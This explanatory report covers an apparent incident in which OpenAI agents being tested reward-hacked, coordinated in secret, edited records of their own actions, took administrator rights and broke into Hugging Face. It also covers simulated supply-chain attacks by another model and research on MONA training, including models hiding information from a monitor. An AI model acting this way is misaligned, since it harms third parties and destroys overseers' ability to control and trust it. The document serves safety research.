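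Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to mislead an inspection that didn't exist. One agent became the main organiser and sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. At least 20% of the agents in the records showed clear interest in altering the account of their own actions, and about 7% had altered parts of it, though every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small test. On July 11 some of the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Of the 533 that had been in the group for at least four hours by then, over 90% took part. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories.

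Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and made the connection the next day.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't reach. It tried to get round its lack of internet access and failed. Within weeks, other agents in training were leaving each other messages, and some had reached the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights over a shared internal service.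 It closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet realise that agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. The agents were looking on Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs that could show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's account emphasizes the search for answers more. Its technical report describes agents that inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. Small (2026), writing in Entrepreneur, reports that OpenAI calls this "reward hacking", meaning behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

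Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence on this point, because they traced messages back to the agents that wrote them and read those agents' reasoning. Many of the agents were already confident that their task had no solution, so an answer key would have been of little use to them. An agent looking only for an answer can stop once it finds the file, but working out how an unseen scorer behaves has no obvious end. That search can spread further, because each new kind of access might supply another clue. The main organiser hoped that Hugging Face's systems were somehow connected to the software the agents were supposed to attack, and it lost interest when other agents found no connection.

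The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because it might help the group, and because they tended to help other agents in general. At least one refused, after reasoning that another agent's activity was malicious.

Some agents also took risks for the group that could only harm their own results. They agreed to experiments that might crash their runs, and several did crash. Others, close to the end of their budget, arranged for information about the scorer to reach the group after they had submitted their work, when they could no longer benefit. One agent called off a more ambitious experiment after estimating the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20% and the chance that the experiment would help at under 5%.

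These conclusions are unusually uncertain. The records contained about 1,300 runs, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable or may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details, but the investigators report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

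### Simulated attacks and a delayed release

GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face incident, also attempted attacks in testing. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, OpenAI's system card for Astra (the safety document published with the model) describes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on people who maintain open-source software. A supply-chain attack reaches users by tampering with software they rely on. Astra also created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without getting it.

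The share of runs in which a model completes an attack is the share in which it tries one multiplied by its success rate. Suppose one model completed attacks in 30% of runs and another in 6%. If both had tried in 40% of runs, with success rates of 75% and 15%, the first would be much more dangerous but no more inclined to leave its task. If both had the same success rate, the first would have tried five times as often. Socket rates Astra far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at cybersecurity, so Astra could complete more attacks even if it tried no more often.

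OpenAI claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. Socket objects that the launch announcement left out the independent findings. Both sets of results could be true, since a model can stay within its scope more reliably in everyday programming and still leave it more often in a hard cybersecurity test.

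The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has seen agents take unauthorised actions on the real internet while it was testing them. Willison points out that AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so he found the outcome entirely unsurprising. Most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. According to IT Brief UK, AISI explained that the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective and explored routes its operators had not foreseen.

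OpenAI writes that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. It then judged the safeguards good enough for release. The delay bears on the premise that competition favours systems with wider plan spaces, because a leading developer accepted it partly to keep its model from acting without permission. Customers who give an agent access to company accounts can also lose money if it does things nobody asked for, so some market pressure works against wide scope.

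### Which causes the evidence separates

At least five factors could explain what happened at OpenAI: more search, wider access, missing safeguards, greater capability, and training that had rewarded agents for exploiting scorers. More than one could have contributed, and no experiment has varied one while holding the others fixed, though some of the cases allow partial comparisons.

The safeguards are the easiest factor to isolate. OpenAI tested its production safeguards against the incident afterwards and believes they would have prevented it. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this question but think it likely that the classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions. The absence of these safeguards explains why nothing stopped the attack, but not why the agents tried to get round their limits, since a classifier blocks an action only after the model has chosen it. The agent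 with the spreadsheet in May had no hacking task, and it also looked for a way past its restrictions when it got stuck.

Access determined how far the agents got. When AlphaEvolve's search found a loophole in a checker, the worst it could do was return a wrong function that scored well. The agents at OpenAI could run commands on a machine with a restricted connection to a shared service, which OpenAI had provided because many ordinary tasks require installing software. Their possible plans therefore included actions that could make more plans possible, and they turned out to be able to alter the barrier around them. AISI's agents faced no such barrier because AISI had given them internet access. Access explains which plans were possible in these cases, but not why the agents chose them.

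More search contributed mainly through the number of agents and the time they ran. Agents ran for days, passed on their findings when their budgets ran low, and reached results that Wijk and colleagues doubt a single agent of similar ability could have reached even over a very long run. An impossible task also prolongs a search, because there is no honest solution to end it. However, nobody has rerun the test with smaller budgets, and the experiments on reasoning length don't fill this gap. They found no general tendency for longer reasoning to produce consistent misconduct, but the models in the shutdown questions could only give answers, not act, and none of the tasks had an objective as faulty as ExploitGym's.

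A weaker model could not have broken into Hugging Face, but it is less clear that capability made agents more likely to try. The research model accounted for 95% of the agents involved, though it was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. That share is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish how many agents of each model it launched. Wijk and colleagues repeat OpenAI's description of the research model as "highly persistent", and persistence may have mattered more than raw ability. A persistent agent given an impossible task is more likely to keep going until only improper solutions are left.

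Training is the most plausible source of the habit, but it has the least direct evidence. OpenAI's technical report calls reward hacking a common problem in training and says that the research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use an unintended message channel and reach the internet. If agents in that period passed more tasks by using forbidden resources, outcome-based training would have reinforced that behavior. A news summary, *The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), goes further, saying that OpenAI had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate. One researcher told the METR team that agents had learned to collaborate with each other in some of their training, which could explain why they were willing to take instructions from strangers and risk their own runs.

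Wijk and colleagues could not check any of this, because the origins of the behaviour in training lay outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine those origins, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its cause. A developer could test the effect of the faulty training period by giving impossible tasks, in a sealed simulation, to two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training included it. Varying the budget in the same simulation would separate the effect of search from that of training.

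Until someone does this, the most likely explanation is that training produced agents that treat the score as the goal, impossible tasks left them no proper way to reach it, and their access and capability determined how much damage they did.

### Shortcuts and instrumental strategies

People who study AI risk disagree about the incident partly because it fits two descriptions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in a post giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader of the post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator can all help with that.

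The reader is right that the agents wanted a shortcut. Nearly everything they did was meant to get a passing score on one benchmark, and they were interested in deceiving an automated scorer rather than people. But the reader's explanation is also close to Bostrom's account of how instrumental strategies arise. Agents with many different tasks sought internet access, administrator rights, extra computing environments and the help of other agents, because all of these would be useful whichever flag they were after.

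One part of the theory, that agents will protect their own operation as a means to their goals, got no support. Several agents volunteered for experiments likely to crash them, which an agent protecting itself for that reason would not do. Some agents studied the resets that interrupted their work, partly to limit the disruption and partly because a reset might erase evidence from their records. These agents were interested in completing the task undetected, which falls well short of trying to prevent people from switching them off.

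The incident also bears on Thorstad's objection that an agent may find a useful step and reject it because of its other values. As far as their written reasoning shows, the agents did think the attack was wrong, but they rarely acted on that view. This is stronger evidence than GPT-4o's refusal to discuss spreading tumours, because the agents had found the plan themselves and could carry it out. However, their cyber safeguards were off and they mostly ran on a research prototype, so the incident doesn't show how often models that people can buy would act this way.

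The wider scope did not make the agents better at the task either. By July 13 the group had found no general way past the scorer it imagined, though many runs ended before their agents could submit anything. The flag they had worked out in the first few hours, before they reached Hugging Face, would have earned a pass. On the impossible tasks that pass would have been false, because nobody could exploit the software as the test required. The remaining tasks could be solved honestly within the test environment and under OpenAI's restrictions.

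## Training that rewards short-range, approved steps

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a score they would receive only at the end of a long task. A developer could instead reward each step as the agent takes it, if an overseer (a person or another model) approves. The agent would keep all its tools, but training would no longer reward it for planning far ahead. Limiting the planning horizon may reduce performance in a different way from limiting permissions.

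### Sparse and dense feedback

In late 2024 Abram Demski, a researcher associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *o1 is a bad idea* that OpenAI's first reasoning model lacked a source of safety that GPT-4 had. GPT-4 learned mostly by imitating human text and absorbed human concepts from it, so it doesn't propose exterminating all life when someone asks how to eliminate cancer. But these concepts are only rough copies, and strong optimisation can find the places where they differ from the originals. o1's training rewards any pattern that leads to better answers. This could improve the reasoning that people read in the chain of thought, or teach the model private ways of prompting itself.

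The discussion under the post turned to how often training gives feedback. Feedback is dense if the learner gets a score every few steps, and sparse if it gets one only at the end of a long task. Demski put training on human ratings at the dense end, because people judge each reply. He put chess at the sparse end, because the result comes after the whole game and the learner has to discover useful intermediate steps for itself. He thought o1 was moving towards sparse feedback, and that later models might learn from complete formal proofs or from winning text-based games.

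One commenter doubted that very sparse feedback could compete with feedback on every step. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. About one attempt in a million succeeds, so a model rewarded only for success almost never gets a reward, whereas one scored after every step can learn immediately. The commenter said evolution managed with very sparse feedback, but used far more time and computation than the world economy could provide.

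This argument weakens as models improve. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the 20 steps in 12% of attempts, and at 99% it completes 200 steps in 13% of attempts. Better models can therefore learn from sparser feedback. The commenter meant goals that take one to ten years with no reward along the way, which Demski had not had in mind. Between these extremes, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned well from a single reward given after thousands of tokens.

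The commenter also expected an agent's instrumental strategies to stay local. Training would teach it to gather whatever resources help with the training task, but not to take power over people unless the task rewarded that. The commenter's example was chess programs, and the reply was that language models, unlike chess programs, deal with the real world, so the same skill at search could have wider effects. The incident at OpenAI gives each side some support. The agents had the local goal of passing one test, but their plans extended to another company's servers.

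Finally, the commenter claimed that limits on instrumental goals make systems more capable, so safety and performance go together. In a formal result from 2015, a limit on planning does improve performance, but only under certain conditions.

### When a shorter horizon plans better

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent that plans with a model of the world estimated from data. The factor γ by which the agent discounts later rewards sets a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps for γ = 0.9. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the γ that the agent plans with from γ_eval, which determines how its performance counts in the end. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's loss compared with the best possible policy (a rule for choosing an action in every state) is at most

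(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) × R + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n).

Here R is the largest reward for one step, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and n the number of times the data include each action in each state. Π is the number of policies that are best under at least one model of the world, given the rewards and γ.

The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second term is the loss from model error. It grows with γ, because mistakes in the model add up over a longer horizon and more policies can look best by chance, and it shrinks as n grows. If H is the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) and H_eval is 1/(1 − γ_eval), the first term equals (H_eval − H) × R, and the second grows at least as fast as H².

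For example, take a problem with 10 states, two actions, rewards from 0 to 1, a true horizon of 10 steps, and δ = 0.05. The table counts all 2^10 = 1,024 policies, which can only make the bound larger.

| Planning horizon | Cost of short sight | Total bound, n = 1,000 | Total bound, n = 4,000 | Total bound, n = 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 7.0 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| 5 steps | 5.0 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
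| 10 steps | 0 | 16.5 | 8.3 | 4.1 |

The shortest of these horizons has the lowest bound with 1,000 samples, the middle one with 4,000, and the full ten-step horizon with 16,000. With Π fixed, quadrupling the data doubles the best horizon until it reaches the true one.

A bound of 16.5 guarantees nothing here, because no policy can lose more than 10. But Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 random problems of this size, where the planner learned from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. The best γ averaged well below the γ_eval of 0.99 and rose with the amount of data.

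Jiang and colleagues tested planning depth on a benchmark called RockSample, where the planner had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures. They ran Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulated sequences per decision. An intermediate depth earned the most reward each time, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations, as it had with more data. A developer who uses more test-time compute therefore has a reason to let the planner look further ahead.

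Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call the 2015 bound loose because it ignores the structure of the problem. If an agent's actions hardly affect what happens later, as when one recommendation has no influence on the next, it loses little by planning only one step ahead. The model-error term in their own bound also falls to zero with enough data. They suggest that short horizons may be especially useful when an agent can see only part of its situation. This might be a more lasting reason to use them, since real agents rarely see everything.

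Current learned models still work best with short plans. The planner in *HaM-World* (2026) did best on four control tasks when it planned 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, its results on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at its usual six, and planning took three to five times as long. It can still complete long tasks with short plans because it observes the real situation and plans again after every action.

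A developer who only wants performance therefore has a reason to keep horizons short while models are poor. This reason weakens as models improve, which scaling is meant to achieve. The theorem also assumes that the reward measures what the developer wants, so it doesn't cover agents that earn high rewards without doing what the developer wants.

### How MONA trains an agent

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a short horizon for safety instead. Their Google DeepMind training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved score through at least two steps that would not have worked separately.

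1. The agent takes one step, such as one turn in a conversation.
2. An overseer scores the step for what it achieved immediately and for how useful it seems for the rest of the task. The overseer predicts this usefulness and doesn't wait to see what happens.
3. Training adjusts the agent's choice using only this score. Rewards for later steps have no effect on it.
4. The agent takes the next step, and the process repeats.

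In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its first action a₁ in state s₁ to maximise

r(s₁, a₁) + E[γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …],

where r is the reward and E an average over possible futures. Under MONA it maximises

r_I(s₁, a₁) + r_A(s₁, a₁),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A the overseer's approval. The approval replaces the whole sum of future rewards, so the agent's foresight comes from the overseer.

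Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests earn 0.9 and lead to a program that earns 0.6, because some tests fail. Trivial tests earn 0.8 and lead to a program that earns 1.0. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests by 1.8 to 1.5. MONA favours the thorough ones by 0.9 to 0.8, even if the overseer does not know what the trivial tests were for.

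Farquhar and colleagues prove that training gives a MONA agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of the current step, so it may learn to make a bad step look good.

MONA restricts scope through its short training horizon and method through the overseer's judgement of what makes a good step. That judgement is the kind of human knowledge that Sutton expects computation to outperform.

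### What the agents did in testing

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which an agent could cheat, and gave both training methods the same step-by-step rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash did the programming task described above. It was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, even if they did not cover the whole problem, and for how many of those tests its program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote simple tests and poor programs. Models trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests, across ten training runs for each method. Because the model was already good at such tasks, the researchers had to start with a prompt telling it that it was a bad programmer, which they think changed its learning in subtle ways.

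In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above the 70% possible from cash flow alone, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. The model had conveyed nationality through its tone. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA model scored about 70%, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

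The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The environment is therefore good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce hidden messages, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused them.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then earn a reward for both. With a one-step horizon and perfect approval, the agent did the task properly, and with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When the approval contained random errors, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but there was still a horizon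 at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to collude, but the agents never settled into collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

The results depended critically on how the overseer decided what to approve. In one version of the loan test, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the result as the approval. The model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. The short horizon didn't help, because the approval was itself based on the real outcome.

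### The cost of approval

MONA agents will miss good steps whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake. An overseer who had to approve each move would have scored it badly, and MONA would have trained the program not to play it. The move's strangeness did not matter in Go because the rules define winning exactly. When a score only approximates what people want, a strange plan may be brilliant or may exploit the score, and people may be unable to tell which.

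How much performance MONA gives up depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the true future value of each step under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If approval equals the future value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. So MONA can exceed human performance, but it does so by improving on the expert's choices one step at a time.

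Their method is for agents whose plans people can no longer judge. They do not recommend it for today's systems. For now, they expect developers to be able to detect most reward hacking, and they would increase monitoring first.

### Doubts and a partial replication

Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, on the podcast AXRP in June and doubted whether MONA had caused the good results. In the programming experiment, trivial tests could be perfectly correct. If the overseer gives them the same score as thorough tests, MONA's training doesn't favour either kind, and the result depends on what the model already tends to write. Lindner said that the rater, another language model, was instructed to judge correctness but probably also slightly favoured comprehensive tests, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He added that both training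 methods used the same rater and only ordinary reinforcement learning led to the trick.

The comparison supports MONA on this point, since only the training method differed. But Filan's objection shows that MONA relies on the first step of a bad plan looking at least slightly worse than an honest step. Lindner expects that this will usually be true, because preparations for cheating tend to look odd.

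Filan also raised an objection that the researcher Richard Ngo had made in 2020. An overseer judges a step by imagining what will follow, and can imagine it wrongly. For example, an overseer might read the first paragraph of a book an AI is writing and picture a finished book that sells well, without noticing that the book would be propaganda for AI, so one-step training would reward the first step of a long plan.

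In a blog post, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that there is no guarantee against this. They add that an agent might think about its own goals and take one step that commits it to pursuing them later, although training gives it no reason to. MONA shortens the horizon that training rewards, but the agent can still consider longer plans in its chain of thought.

A model can also cheat within a single step. Some models in the programming test wrote code that listed each test input with its expected output, and the researchers discouraged this only by penalising long programs. Lindner argues that such tricks are easier to detect because an agent has fewer options in one step than in ten.

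In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. In Google DeepMind's released results, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera 91.5% of the time, while a MONA agent with perfect approval never blocked it and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath checked these figures in the released data but didn't repeat the training. With his best learned overseer, the agent also never blocked the camera, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

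The absence of cheating means little, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. Longer training might have restored the agent's skill or brought back the cheating. His overseer also learned to predict how likely the agent was to cheat, which required someone to know about the camera trick beforehand. MONA is attractive mainly because its overseer doesn't need this knowledge.

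### Whether approval improves with computation

*The Sweet Lesson*, an online essay, applies Sutton's claim to safety research and concludes that safety methods should also improve with more computation. One example is debate, in which two AI assistants argue before a judge. A longer debate should make the judge more confident that the assistants are being honest. A commenter on the essay adds that larger reward models, trained on more data, are harder for a model of a given size to exploit.

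More computation might improve MONA's approval, though not its short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to be slow and expensive, since the scoring happens during training. The overseer could commission a research project on a single step or open a prediction market. A reader of their blog post imagined a training run of ten trillion tokens, with a trillion small actions and 10,000 tokens of debate about each. The debates would take 1,000 times as many tokens as the agent's own work. In reply, someone recommended steps of about 100 actions, which would reduce the ratio to ten. But longer steps also leave more room for the single-step tricks that MONA doesn't prevent.

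If an agent searches through more candidate steps against the same overseer, it will find more of the overseer's mistakes, just as a wide search does with a noisy checker. A developer who gives the agent ten times the computation may therefore have to strengthen the overseer to keep the system as safe as before.

MONA also rules out the source of foresight that has scaled best, which is learning from results as AlphaZero did. The overseer must not work backwards from the agent's outcomes, because the cheating could then return, as it did with the frozen copy. Instead, it has to predict consequences by reasoning about them. Better reasoning models should help, and debate might too, but none of the experiments tested whether approval improves as the overseer gets more computation. Until someone tests this, it is reasonable to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to keep an advantage in measured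 performance, and that advantage to be largest where the agent's plans are hardest for the overseer to follow.

If so, a developer that adopted MONA when its competitors did not would risk losing ground. In the blog post, Farquhar hopes that a coalition will support designs that aim for good enough results instead of the best possible ones, as long as people still get what they want from AI. He calls this a gamble and does not claim that competition will favour the method.
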